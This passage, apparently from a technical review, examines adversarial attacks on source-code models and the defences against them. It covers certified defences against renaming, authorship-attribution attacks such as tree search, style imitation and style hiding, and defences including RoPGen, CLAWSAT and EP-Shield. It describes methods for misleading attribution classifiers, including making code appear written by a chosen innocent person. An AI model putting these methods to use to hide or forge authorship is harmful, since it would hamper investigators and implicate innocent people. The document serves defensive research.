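Suppose each copy of the earlier program with seven identifiers keeps one name, and the model is right only when that name is one of five helpful ones. With enough copies, both bounds approach 5/7, or 71%. For r = 2, the formula gives 5/7 − (2/7 × 5/7), or 0.51, so it certifies two renamings. But an attacker who replaces two of the helpful names could reduce the correct share to 3/7, or 43%, and win the vote. Levine and Feizi subtract β in full, which gives 0.43 for two renamings and 0.57 for one, so their rule correctly certifies only one renaming.

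Zeng and colleagues use a similar shortcut. They validly multiply by the probability that the model is right on copies that keep a changed word, but they estimate that probability from the overall share of correct votes. They checked that the two values were similar for randomly chosen words, which doesn't show that they are similar for words an attacker would choose. The shortcut makes no difference when the vote is unanimous, as in the worked example, but it can matter when the vote is close.

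Han and colleagues also define r inconsistently. In their theorem, the guarantee covers changes to up to r identifiers, but in their description of the algorithm it covers changes to fewer than r. If the published averages follow the description, they overstate the number of identifiers that can safely be changed by one, so 1.63 would mean 0.63.

A defender who wants a firm guarantee against renaming could mask every name. Then k and β are both 0, and the certificate covers any number of renamed identifiers. With numbered placeholders, all 100 copies would be identical, so one would be enough, and ENBECOME would simply normalise names.

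## How is a program's author identified, and how are such systems attacked and defended?

Replacing every name in a program with a numbered placeholder stops renaming attacks, but in authorship attribution it also removes some of the evidence of who wrote the program. A defence for this task therefore has to withstand changes of style while still using style to identify the author.

RoPGen, a training method built for attribution, defends fairly well against edits like those in its training data. But experiments in the same paper show that training against one attack may give little protection against another. When a model was trained on examples from one attack, a second attack that uses many of the same edits still succeeded every time.

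### Four kinds of evidence

Attribution can help investigators trace malicious code, settle copyright disputes and detect plagiarism. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, sort the evidence of a programmer's style into four kinds. (They are not the team behind SPACE.)

- Layout: indentation, blank lines, brackets and comments.
- Lexical evidence: the words and symbols in the program, such as variable names and keywords, and how often each occurs.
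- Syntactic evidence: the shape of the program's syntax tree, which records how its expressions and statements nest.
- Semantic evidence: how control and data flow through the program, for example whether the author prefers `for` or `while`.

Layout is weak evidence because anyone can change it with a code formatter. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) trained a classifier on layout alone that identified 27.5% of 204 programmers. After they ran a formatter over the test files, it identified 4.5%. The other kinds of evidence are harder to change. For example, to replace `int` with a different type, an attacker has to check every place where the program uses the variable.

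### Contest files and GitHub files

Quiring and colleagues collected Google Code Jam files like those in the Normalize-and-Predict tests, containing 204 programmers' solutions to the same eight problems. They left out broken solutions and formatted the rest uniformly. Because each test uses a problem that was not in the training data, a model can't succeed by recognising what each author usually works on.

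Li and colleagues use these C++ files and three other datasets.

| Dataset | Authors | Files | Average lines per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCJ-C++ | 204 | 1,632 | 74 |
| GCJ-Java | 74 | 2,396 | 139 |
| GitHub-C | 67 | 2,072 | 88 |
| GitHub-Java | 40 | 2,827 | 76 |

The GitHub files are more realistic, but a model can more easily succeed on them by recognising a project's vocabulary instead of the author's habits. Li and colleagues train on nine tenths of the files and test on the rest, so files from one project can appear in both sets. For GitHub-C, they reduce this risk by deleting comments and dropping files that share more than 60% of their lines with another file. Attribution is harder still on real version histories. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which accuracy fell sharply when attribution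 moved from benchmarks to such histories.

Sometimes a program contains too little evidence of who wrote it, even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven code models on five contest and GitHub datasets, where the models averaged 96% accuracy. The models averaged only 67% on 4,753 solutions by 198 programmers from the practice site LeetCode. These solutions are short, and many programmers write the same one. For example, most use the same one-step test to check whether a number is a power of two. Dipongkor and colleagues also attribute the models' lower accuracy on C++ (64%) than on C# (94%) to similar solutions. However, the C++ solutions came from 142 programmers and the C# ones from only 4, which could explain much of the difference.

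### Two attribution models

*Towards Large-Scale and Robust Code Authorship Identification with Deep Feature Learning* (Abuhamad, 2020) describes DL-CAIS, a three-stage system that relies on lexical evidence.

1. It counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, such as `ans` or `cin int`, and gives each a TF-IDF weight. In its usual form, this weight is the term's frequency in the file multiplied by log(number of files / number of files that contain the term). Suppose `cin` occurs in 1,400 of 1,632 files and `freopen` in 100. One use of `freopen` then weighs about 18 times as much as one use of `cin`, because far fewer authors use it.
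2. A recurrent neural network and further layers turn the weights into a new set of numbers that separates the authors better.
3. A random forest of 300 decision trees votes on the author.

PbNN, the path-based neural network of Bogomolov and colleagues, breaks a program into paths between the leaves of its syntax tree. In `total = total + 1`, one path runs from the first `total` up to the assignment and down to the `1`. PbNN turns each path and the tokens at its ends into numbers, combines them and calculates a probability for each author. Because the tokens include variable names, PbNN uses lexical as well as syntactic evidence.

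DL-CAIS averages 88.8% accuracy on the four datasets and PbNN 85.8%.

### Why a model can't ignore style altogether

A model that gave the same answer for all programs that behave identically would be ideal for vulnerability detection but useless for attribution. Except on problems that accept several outputs, two correct solutions to the same Code Jam problem give the same output on every legal input, so they are equivalent programs. A fully invariant classifier would therefore name the same author for all 204 solutions and be right about one of them, or 0.5%.

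It is also unclear how much an attacker may change a program before its original author label stops making sense. Suppose Alice edits her solution until it is identical to Bob's. She still wrote the program, but no classifier could tell that from the text. The set of allowed edits, S(x), therefore needs a limit for robust accuracy to be meaningful. Quiring and colleagues rule out copied code, heavy obfuscation and implausible constructions, and look for short sequences of edits. Li and colleagues further limit the same search to at most three edits, so that most of the author's style survives.

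### Hiding and imitation

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model names anyone except the real author. A targeted attack has to make it name one particular person. If y is the real author and t the chosen one, the two goals are

```
untargeted:  f(x′) ≠ y
targeted:    f(x′) = t,  where t ≠ y
```

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model attributes a program to anyone but its real author, which is enough for a programmer who wants to publish anonymously. Someone who wants to blame malware on an innocent colleague needs a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model attributes the program to that colleague. With 204 authors, any of 203 wrong answers is a success for an untargeted attack, but only one is for a targeted attack. The distinction doesn't arise in vulnerability detection because there is only one wrong answer.

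To calculate success rates, Li and colleagues divide successful untargeted attacks by the number of programs the model attributed correctly before the attack, but they divide successful targeted attacks by the total number of test programs.

### A search for a few telling edits

Quiring and colleagues' attacker can submit programs and see the model's score for every author. The attack has 36 transformations, which change loops, variable declarations, library calls, names and smaller habits such as optional braces. (The Normalize-and-Predict papers count 42 edits in it, probably because some transformations can make more than one kind of edit.)

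The fragments below are adapted from one of their examples, in which the target author prefers `while` loops and C-style output.

```cpp
for (long long ccr = 1; ccr <= t; ++ccr) {
    cout << "Case #" << ccr << ": " << setprecision(7) << ans << "\n";
}

long long ccr = 1;
while (ccr <= t) {
    printf("Case #%lld: %.7f\n", ccr, ans);
    ++ccr;
}
```

In the full program, the attack also gave the type `double` a new name, and the model then attributed the code to the target.

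A single edit often leaves the scores unchanged, so a search that looks only one step ahead can stall. Quiring and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is a transformation.

1. The search follows the tree to a version it has not yet explored. It alternates between branches with good scores and branches it has rarely tried.
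2. From that version, it generates several sequences of up to five transformations and submits the resulting programs to the victim model.
3. It adds the new versions to the tree and passes their scores back to every earlier version on the path.
4. After a set number of rounds, it makes the first move with the best average score and starts again from there.

The attack stops when it succeeds, reaches its limit or no longer makes progress. Quiring and colleagues ran it against a random forest that used lexical and syntactic features and against their own version of Abuhamad's system. For the targeted attacks, they chose 20 programmers and tried to make each one's code look like the code of each of the other 19.

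| Victim | Untargeted | Targeted, with two files by the target author | Targeted, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.2% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| Abuhamad's system | 99.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |

Most successful untargeted attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines each. The changes were also hard to spot. Fifteen students and professionals who sorted files into original and modified ones were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

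All the altered programs gave the right output on the contest's test files, but that doesn't prove that they're equivalent to the originals. One transformation replaces a C++ string, which can grow, with an array of fixed size, so a long enough input would break the altered program but not the original.

Hiding the scores makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. Quiring and colleagues trained a substitute model on other files by the same authors, attacked it, and submitted the resulting programs to the real random forest. Their targeted attacks still succeeded 52% of the time. Liu, Ji and colleagues, in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers*, train their substitute to copy the victim model's answers. Their untargeted attack misled the victim models on more than 30% of programs with 1,600 candidate programmers. They report that it also works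 on models retrained on adversarial code.

### Copying a style without asking the model

Li and colleagues' own attack doesn't query the target model. It describes a programmer's style with 23 attributes. Five concern single words or symbols, such as whether names are written as `myCount` or `my_count`. Fourteen concern statements, three concern blocks such as loops and conditions, and one concerns the size and nesting of functions. The list leaves out layout, rare habits and anything a tool can't change automatically.

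To imitate another author, the attack measures the 23 attributes in the attacker's program and in sample files by that author. It averages the numerical attributes over the sample files and, for the others, ranks the values by frequency. It then rewrites the program wherever the two styles differ. In the paper's example, they differ in four attributes: the names of temporary variables, the input and output functions, the loops and the depth of nesting. The attack changes all four, splitting the main function in two to reduce the nesting.

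Style hiding uses the same procedure but chooses the target author automatically. The attack estimates how many lines it would have to change to imitate each of the other authors, and favours one who requires many changes, because that leaves less of the original style.

This takes about 1.5 seconds per program, while the tree search takes 2,417 seconds. Against DL-CAIS on GCJ-C++, hiding succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the tree search, which was limited to three edits. Even setting the attributes to random values succeeded 77.9% of the time.

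The limit on edits matters much more for targeted attacks. The tree search made DL-CAIS attribute only 22.2% of programs to the chosen author with at most three edits, and 38.8% with at most five. Quiring and colleagues' unrestricted version reached 81.3% against a similar model.

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, have since run both kinds of attack against general-purpose language models.

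### How RoPGen trains a model

RoPGen adds two kinds of altered programs to the training data and changes how the network learns from them.

First, it runs the imitation attack on the training programs, rewriting each one in the style of every other author but keeping the real author as the label. If Alice's program now has Bob's loops and naming habits but is still labelled "Alice", the model has to find some other sign of her. Doing this for all seven training files from each of 204 authors would produce 289,884 extra programs.

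Second, RoPGen makes programs with smaller changes of style. If tree-search examples are available, it applies the sequence of edits that produced each example to every training program. Otherwise, it changes one attribute at a time.

Third, it trains several narrower networks inside the full one. A sub-network of width 0.8 uses only the first 80% of the nodes in each layer, and shares their weights with the full network. The full network receives the original programs and the imitations (u, with author v), while the sub-networks receive the programs with smaller changes (u′, with author v′). The total loss is

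```
L = l(f_θ(u), v)  +  sum over j of  l(f_θj(u′), v′)
```

where l is the ordinary classification loss, θ stands for all the weights and θj for those in sub-network j. For DL-CAIS on GCJ-C++, there are three sub-networks, with widths between 0.8 and 1. Each update adds up the gradients from all of them. Li and colleagues hope that different parts of the network will then learn different signs of an author, so that an attacker has to remove more of them.

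The method increased PbNN's training time on GCJ-C++ from 65.5 to 5,876 seconds, but the trained model runs almost as fast as one trained without it.

### Does protection carry over between the two attacks?

Li and colleagues also trained DL-CAIS with parts of RoPGen removed and with simpler methods. They trained some versions on only one of the two attacks, which shows how well each kind of training transfers. The table gives attack success rates on GCJ-C++.

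| Training | Tree search, untargeted | Style hiding | Tree search, targeted | Style imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 94.8% | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Tree-search examples added | 61.4% | 100.0% | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Imitations added | 80.6% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 3.2% |
| Both added | 63.5% | 15.8% | 25.4% | 5.1% |
| RoPGen without imitations | 61.3% | 65.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| RoPGen without sub-networks | 62.7% | 15.4% | 21.3% | 3.8% |
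| Full RoPGen | 58.3% | 15.0% | 19.4% | 3.4% |

Training on tree-search examples lowered the success rate of untargeted tree search from 87.7% to 61.4%, but the success rate of style hiding rose from 94.8% to 100.0%. Li and colleagues attacked files by 20 authors, probably about 140 correctly attributed programs, so the rise amounts to only about seven programs. That is poor evidence that the training made style hiding more effective, but the training clearly gave no protection against it.

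Transfer in the other direction was nearly as bad. Training on imitations cut the success rate of style hiding to 15.8%, but untargeted tree search still succeeded 80.6% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of data did about as well against each attack as a model trained on that attack alone.

This is surprising because the attacks share many edits, such as renaming variables, swapping loops and replacing C++ output functions with C ones. But the tree search combines at most three edits, which it chooses by testing them on the model, while style hiding changes every attribute that differs from the chosen author's. Examples with at most three changes evidently didn't prepare the model for programs in which most of the familiar habits were gone.

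RoPGen without imitations did better, with style hiding succeeding 65.0% of the time. It also learned from the tree search's edits, but it applied each sequence of edits to every training program and used sub-networks. Either change could explain the improvement, and the table has no row that tests them separately. The sub-networks seem to add little once the model has all the training data. Removing them raised the success rate of untargeted tree search by 4.4 points and that of style hiding by 0.4.

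Li and colleagues also tried a version of the min-max approach that looks for the most damaging change to a single attribute. It reduced style imitation to 24.2% but left hiding at 94.2%.

The low rates for full RoPGen come from testing familiar attacks on new programs. RoPGen's first step runs the imitation attack on its own training data, and style hiding uses the same transformations. Its second step does much the same with the tree search. Li and colleagues call style imitation and hiding "new" attacks, and they were new to the literature, though not to the trained model. The closest results to a test on an unseen attack are the 65.0% for style hiding without imitations in training, and the 80.6% for tree search without tree-search examples in training.

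Since the style attack never queries the victim model, it can't adapt to the defence. An attacker who tried several authors' styles and checked the defended model's answer each time would have many more chances to succeed than one who submits a single restyled program.

The tree search does query the model it attacks, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they repeated it against each defended model. At 2,417 seconds per program, a full set of 3,040 targeted attacks would take about 85 days if run one after another. If they reused stored examples, a fresh search against each model would probably succeed more often. Allowing five edits instead of three also helped the attacker here, with untargeted tree search succeeding against RoPGen 66.6% of the time.

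### Other datasets and the cost in accuracy

RoPGen reduced style hiding on all four datasets, but its effect on ordinary accuracy depended on the model.

| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RoPGen | Hiding, ordinary | Hiding, RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-CAIS, GCJ-C++ | 88.2% | 92.1% | 94.8% | 15.0% |
| DL-CAIS, GitHub-C | 79.9% | 84.9% | 75.0% | 12.4% |
| DL-CAIS, GCJ-Java | 98.5% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 10.9% |
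| DL-CAIS, GitHub-Java | 88.4% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 4.2% |
| PbNN, GCJ-C++ | 84.8% | 67.6% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| PbNN, GitHub-C | 76.7% | 79.7% | 42.7% | 11.6% |
| PbNN, GCJ-Java | 86.2% | 83.6% | 60.3% | 25.0% |
| PbNN, GitHub-Java | 95.4% | 86.1% | 64.5% | 25.7% |

DL-CAIS became slightly more accurate on average, probably because it gained so much training data. PbNN's accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 17.2 on GCJ-C++, where it misattributed about 280 more of the 1,632 files. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but PbNN may depend more on the habits that the imitations make unreliable.

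Untargeted success rates do not reflect this loss because they cover only programs that the model gets right without an attack. Multiplying accuracy by the share of attacks that fail gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack, since the attacks covered 20 authors and the accuracy covers all 204. For PbNN on GCJ-C++, RoPGen raises this estimate from about 4% to 44% under style hiding, but only from about 16% to 27% under tree search, where the attack's success rate fell from 81.3% to 60.0%. The gain outweighs the 17-point loss on unattacked files if more than about 30% of files come from attackers who use style hiding, or about 61% if they use tree search.

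On the same data, RoPGen does not reduce DL-CAIS's accuracy on unaltered files, and the model is still about 78% accurate under style hiding and 38% under tree search. With Normalize-and-Predict, a similar network was 49.9% accurate against an informed search that could make many more edits, though it was only 78.7% accurate on unaltered files.

### Pre-trained models and single edits

More recent code models resist simple style changes better than PbNN. Dipongkor and colleagues used GPT-4 to make one kind of edit at a time to LeetCode solutions, following 28 instructions. They submitted all 114,016 results to LeetCode, which accepted 41.85% as correct. After checking that GPT-4 had made the requested edit and no other, they had 35,498 programs for the test. The edits misled PbNN 42.18% of the time, CodeBERT 17.83%, GraphCodeBERT 17.92% and UniXcoder 25.42%.

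Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the difference to how many kinds of code element each model relies on. They measured how much each kind contributed to the models' answers. PbNN relied mostly on comments and on preprocessor lines such as `#include`, and UniXcoder mostly on identifiers. CodeBERT used a wider mix, so it still had other evidence after an attack removed all the comments. This explanation is plausible, but the attack makes only one kind of edit at a time, which favours models that use a wider mix. An attacker who combined several kinds of edit could remove the other evidence too.

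They also tested two models with a form of pre-training that resembles a defence. ContraBERT starts from CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT and learns to represent a program and its altered copies similarly. The alterations include renaming variables, reordering statements and inserting dead code. Overall, the single edits misled the two ContraBERT models slightly less often than the models they came from (15.72% instead of 17.83%, and 16.64% instead of 17.92%). The benefit was larger for the kinds of edits used in pre-training.

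That benefit didn't stop an attack that searched for the most effective names. ALERT only renames variables, and ContraBERT's pre-training included such renaming, yet ALERT succeeded at least 67% of the time against each of the five smaller models, including both versions of ContraBERT. It averaged 72%, compared with 21% for GPT-4's renaming. Dipongkor and colleagues point out that ALERT has an advantage because it gets its candidate names from the same pre-trained model that the victim came from. Even so, pre-training with arbitrary new names was not enough to protect ContraBERT from names chosen to mislead it.

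### Checking a claimed author

All of these systems choose from a fixed list of authors. Ravich and Fire's system instead predicts whether two pieces of work have the same author, so it can handle people who were not in its training data. They fine-tuned UniXcoder on changes to the Linux kernel and the messages describing them. The data cover 398,505 changes by 4,474 developers, and no developer appears in both the training and test sets. The model represents each change as a vector and measures the similarity of two changes by the angle between their vectors. About 93% of the time, it gives a random pair by the same author a higher similarity than a random pair by different authors.

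They then tested it, without retraining, on real cases in which attackers had published malicious changes under other people's names. In a 2021 attack on the PHP programming language, both forged changes ranked in the most suspicious 1.03% of the review queue. In a 2026 campaign with 28 forgeries that the system could score, a reviewer would typically have had to check one harmless change before reaching the forged one.

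Those attackers had no reason to expect a check on their style, so the tests don't show how well the system would work against deliberate imitation. The messages also contributed more to the system's average accuracy than the code did. An impostor can rewrite a message without touching the program, which is much easier than changing the code's style while preserving its behaviour.

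## Does a defence carry over to a task it was not built for?

How well a defence carries over to a new task depends on what the defender reuses. Repeating a training method on each new task works fairly well, though it can be slow. In tests of a system called CLAWSAT, a model pre-trained to be robust kept little of that robustness after fine-tuning, unless the fine-tuning was also adversarial. EP-Shield, reused without changes on authorship attribution, repaired about 70% of adversarial examples, compared with over 95% on vulnerability detection.

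### What the defender reuses

- A training method: adversarial training, SPACE, MARVEL and RoPGen all change the victim model's weights, so the defender has to run them again for every task, using that task's labels.
- A finished defence: the same EP-Shield purifier can stand in front of a model for any task.
- A robust encoder: the encoder is the part of a network that turns a program into a vector. The defender makes it robust before choosing a task, then adds an output layer and fine-tunes.

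RoPGen's training method can carry over to tasks it was not built for. When Han and colleagues used it to retrain CodeBERT for vulnerability detection and clone detection, attacks succeeded much less often. Accuracy on unaltered programs rose slightly, from 61.86% to 63.40% for vulnerability detection and from 96.72% to 97.30% for clone detection. However, the retraining took 39 hours for vulnerability detection and 95 hours for clone detection, whereas SPACE took 37 minutes and just under three hours.

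Each of those models trained on examples from the task it was tested on, so the task was new to RoPGen's designers but not to the defended model. A purifier or a robust encoder promises more, because much of the work is finished before the new task comes along. (So does ENBECOME's vote, which also helped on two further datasets, but Han and colleagues didn't try it on authorship.)

### Why a robust encoder might help

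Suppose an encoder g turns a program x into a vector, and a final layer with weights W gives each label a score, f(x) = W g(x). Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a stable encoder limits what an attack can achieve, whatever the labels mean. If the model gives x the label y, an altered version x′ gets the same label as long as

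```
‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ < ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖   for every other label j
```

The left side is how far the attack moves the program's vector, and the top of the fraction is y's lead over label j. The bound holds because the attack changes that lead by (W_y − W_j) · (g(x′) − g(x)), and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the lead is 2 and W_y − W_j has length 4, the attack must move the program's vector by at least 0.5 to change the answer. Nern and colleagues considered small numerical changes to the input, but the proof depends on the input only through g(x) and g(x′), so it also works for a renamed program.

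But the encoder has to be stable on the new task's inputs, and stability on the old task's inputs doesn't guarantee that. Nern and colleagues took an image encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured how far attacks could move its vectors on other datasets. The vectors moved by 2.75 on average for the Intel Image photographs but by 53.2 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Almost no Fashion-MNIST image met the condition above, and accuracy fell steeply under attack. Nern and colleagues think the likely cause is the low resolution of the Fashion-MNIST images.

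Stability is also no guarantee of accuracy. An encoder that gave every program the same vector would be perfectly stable and completely useless.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the defender trains the final layer. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) makes the same assumption and proves, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that robustness from adversarial pre-training can survive ordinary training on a new task. But engineers usually fine-tune the whole network, which changes the encoder.

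### CLAWSAT: robust pre-training, then fine-tuning

Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, measured what fine-tuning does to a robust code encoder. Their starting point was ContraCode, an earlier method of contrastive pre-training. Contrastive pre-training needs no labels. It makes altered copies of each program and teaches the encoder to give the copies similar vectors while keeping different programs apart. For a program P with vector z and a copy P′ with vector z′, the loss is

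```
loss(P, P′) = − log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/t) / sum over k of exp(sim(z, z_k)/t) ]
```

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, k runs over the other programs in the batch, including the copy, and t is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near from distant programs. The full loss averages this over both directions.

ContraCode alters its copies at random. Jia and colleagues' pre-training method, CLAW, adds a copy designed to be difficult. It picks a place in the program and uses the encoder's gradients to find the edit there that raises loss(P, P′) most. The encoder then learns to lower

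```
loss(P, random copy) + loss(random copy, adversarial copy)
```

The edits rename variables, parameters and object fields, rewrite true/false constants, or insert print statements and dead code. Jia and colleagues pre-trained on about 500,000 Python methods and 600,000 Java methods.

They then fine-tuned the encoder for summarisation in both languages, code completion in Python (writing the next six tokens) and clone detection in Java. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the model on every batch of programs. Jia and colleagues found that this moved the encoder's weights much further from their pre-trained values than fine-tuning without attacks did (a distance of 323 on summarisation, compared with 208). In each epoch, their alternative, staggered adversarial training (SAT), makes an ordinary pass over the data and then a separate pass on attacked programs. It moved the weights by 233.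 CLAWSAT is CLAW followed by SAT.

### How much of the robustness survives?

Jia and colleagues score every task with F1, from 0 to 100. With the encoder frozen, CLAW clearly outperformed ContraCode on Python summaries under attack, scoring 19.05 against 15.47, although both scored about 25.5 on unaltered programs. On Java summaries, CLAW's advantage under attack was only half a point (17.14 against 16.63).

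But frozen encoders do poorly on these tasks, so the results after full fine-tuning matter more. Each cell below gives the score on unaltered programs, then the score under attack.

| Pre-training, fine-tuning | Python summaries | Java summaries | Python completion | Java clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary | 33.33 / 26.16 | 38.42 / 29.89 | 56.72 / 53.89 | 67.20 / 64.35 |
| ContraCode, ordinary | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.37 / 33.01 | 57.70 / 54.83 | 69.25 / 68.86 |
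| CLAW, ordinary | 36.57 / 29.97 | 41.23 / 33.53 | 57.65 / 54.75 | 69.63 / 68.95 |
| CLAW, adversarial on every batch | 32.97 / 32.65 | 38.86 / 36.10 | 57.44 / 57.12 | 69.40 / 69.00 |
| ContraCode, SAT | 41.01 / 39.80 | 41.27 / 38.14 | 58.04 / 57.01 | 69.47 / 69.08 |
| CLAW, SAT (CLAWSAT) | 42.12 / 40.70 | 41.77 / 38.80 | 58.80 / 57.21 | 69.73 / 69.25 |

CLAWSAT has the best score under attack on all four tasks. When attacked, it keeps 97% of its normal score on Python summaries, 93% on Java summaries, 97% on completion and 99% on clone detection.

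Most of this comes from the adversarial fine-tuning (SAT). After ordinary fine-tuning, CLAW's lead over ContraCode under attack is 1.00 point on Python summaries and 0.52 on Java summaries, and the two models score within 0.1 points of each other on the other two tasks. Elsewhere, the paper gives CLAW's Java score as 32.53 rather than 33.53, which would put CLAW behind. Switching ContraCode from ordinary fine-tuning to SAT adds 10.83 points on Python summaries, 5.13 on Java summaries and 2.18 on completion. Replacing ContraCode with CLAW then adds 0.90, 0.66 and 0.20 points on the same three tasks.

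Even those last gains seem to reflect better general accuracy more than robustness. With SAT, the CLAW model loses 1.42 points under attack on Python summaries, and the ContraCode model loses 1.21. CLAW also loses slightly more than ContraCode on completion and clone detection, but slightly less on Java summaries.

Another experiment by Jia and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They limited the edits in each stage of training to either replacements, which are mostly renaming, or insertions. The scores are for summarising Python code under attack.

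| Edits in pre-training | Fine-tuned on replacements | Fine-tuned on insertions | Fine-tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 39.84 | 34.96 | 40.75 |
| Insertions | 40.38 | 35.24 | 40.38 |
| Both | 40.54 | 34.91 | 40.70 |

In the middle column, where fine-tuning covered only insertions, the encoder pre-trained on replacements has no clear advantage. This suggests that protection against renaming did not survive from pre-training, assuming the test attack used both kinds of edit throughout, which Jia and colleagues don't state. Changing the edits used in fine-tuning moves the score by five or six points, while changing those used in pre-training moves it by about half a point.

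CLAWSAT is therefore a good defence, but like RoPGen, it has to be retrained for each task for the most part. The attack in the tests also used the same edits and gradient search as in training. By default, that attack changes one place in the program. When Jia and colleagues let it change five, CLAWSAT scored 38.10 on Python summaries and ContraCode scored 25.14. The clone-detection result is less informative because the attack lowered even ContraCode's score by only 0.39 points, which left little to defend against.

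Jia and colleagues did not test authorship attribution. Contrastive pre-training seems poorly suited to it, because the loss trains the encoder to ignore changes to the names in code, and an author's choice of names is part of their style. ContraBERT's similar pre-training gave little protection on that task.

### EP-Shield on authorship attribution

EP-Shield avoids the problem of fine-tuning because its weights don't change. Mu and colleagues trained it on repairs for clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation, then put it in front of a CodeBERT model that identifies who wrote Google Code Jam programs. The table gives defence success rates for CodeBERT on that task and on vulnerability detection.

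| Defence and attack | Vulnerability detection | Authorship attribution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-Shield, MHM | 95.10% | 70.76% | −24.34 |
| EP-Shield, ALERT | 97.27% | 76.92% | −20.35 |
| EP-Shield, RNNS | 99.50% | 68.97% | −30.53 |
| Adversarial training, MHM | 91.02% | 58.43% | −32.59 |
| Adversarial training, ALERT | 92.40% | 65.38% | −27.02 |
| Adversarial training, RNNS | 73.02% | 60.92% | −12.10 |

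Mu and colleagues write that EP-Shield does better here "even when both dataset and attack mechanism are unseen". Only the RNNS attack meets both conditions, because EP-Shield had trained on examples from MHM and ALERT.

The new task weakens EP-Shield much more than the unfamiliar attack, RNNS, does. With each of the three attacks, its repair rate falls by between 20 and 31 points when it moves to authorship attribution. On that task, its repair rate for RNNS's examples is only 1.8 points lower than for MHM's and 8 points lower than for ALERT's. On vulnerability detection, RNNS's examples are easier to repair than those from either of the other attacks.

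A 69% success rate on a new attack and a new task is still useful, because the undefended model gets all of these examples wrong and a random guess among the 66 possible authors would be right about 1.5% of the time.

### Why did repair work less well?

The most obvious explanation is that repair erases an author's style. An author who always writes `mant` becomes harder to recognise once EP-Shield has changed it to `mantissa`. Contest code may be especially exposed because its names are short. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on authorship models replaced variables whose original names averaged 3.7 to 4.4 characters, compared with 5.5 to 6.6 in clone detection.

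Mu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The adversarially trained model doesn't rename anything, yet its success rate fell by even more than EP-Shield's on MHM and ALERT. Something about the task or the data must therefore make these examples harder for both defences, and it might account for much of EP-Shield's fall.

There are several candidates, all of them untested:

- The number of labels. With 66 authors instead of two labels, the model can move from one wrong answer to another.
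- The amount of training data. CodeBERT learns each author's style from about eight files, so many of its correct answers may be close calls.
- The programming language. The clone and vulnerability data are in Java, and the size of the summarisation set matches the Java part of its source, CodeSearchNet. The standard authorship files are in Python, so EP-Shield may never have practised repairing that language.
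- New programs. EP-Shield's success rate on vulnerability detection may be too high, because it had probably trained on other versions of the same programs.

Python800, one of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, could help separate these causes. In this task, a model must recognise which problem a Python program solves. Like authorship attribution, it has short programs and many labels, but the right answer depends on what the program does, not who wrote it. RNNS misled CodeBERT on 77.88% of these programs, so there would be plenty to repair. If EP-Shield did well on Python800 and poorly on authorship, lost style would be the most likely reason for the difference. If it did poorly on both, the language or the number of labels would be a better explanation.

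Results for another victim model would also help, because Mu and colleagues tested authorship attribution only with CodeBERT, and differences between tasks may not hold for other models. In *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025), the attack misled CodeBERT more often on authorship attribution (25.53%) than on vulnerability detection (10.46%), but it misled CodeT5 more often on vulnerability detection (40.64%) than on authorship attribution (22.55%).

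### How many programs were there?

Mu and colleagues don't say how many adversarial examples they used for authorship, but the percentages help narrow down the number. The usual test set has only 132 files. Up to that size, RNNS's two results, 60.92% and 68.97%, fit only 53 and 60 out of 87. ALERT's results fit 17 and 20 out of 26, but also some multiples, such as 34 and 40 out of 52. MHM's 58.43% must be 52 out of 89. No whole number of programs gives exactly 70.76%, but 63 out of 89 is 70.79%, so the published figure may be slightly wrong.

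On these totals, EP-Shield leads adversarial training by 3 programs for ALERT, 7 for RNNS and 11 for MHM. If both defences received the same examples, only the programs on which they disagree help to decide which is better. If neither were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The strongest possible evidence for EP-Shield on ALERT would be three disagreements, all in its favour, and the chance of a result that lopsided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. A lead of three programs therefore can't be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

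For RNNS, it depends on how many programs went the other way.

| Only EP-Shield right | Only adversarial training right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |

EP-Shield's lead is significant only if adversarial training did better on at most one program, which seems unlikely. If the two defences' successes were unrelated, adversarial training would do better on about 16 of the 87. They probably do tend to succeed on the same easy programs, but the overlap would have to be almost complete for the lead to be significant.

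The lead of 11 on MHM is more reliable and would remain significant even if up to seven programs went the other way. The ALERT result would also be stronger if the total were 52. A lead of six is significant if no programs went the other way (p = 0.03).

EP-Shield is ahead of adversarial training on all three attacks, but this is at best weak evidence that it is better on this task. The attacks started from the same small test set, so many of the examples are probably versions of the same files, and the three results are not independent.

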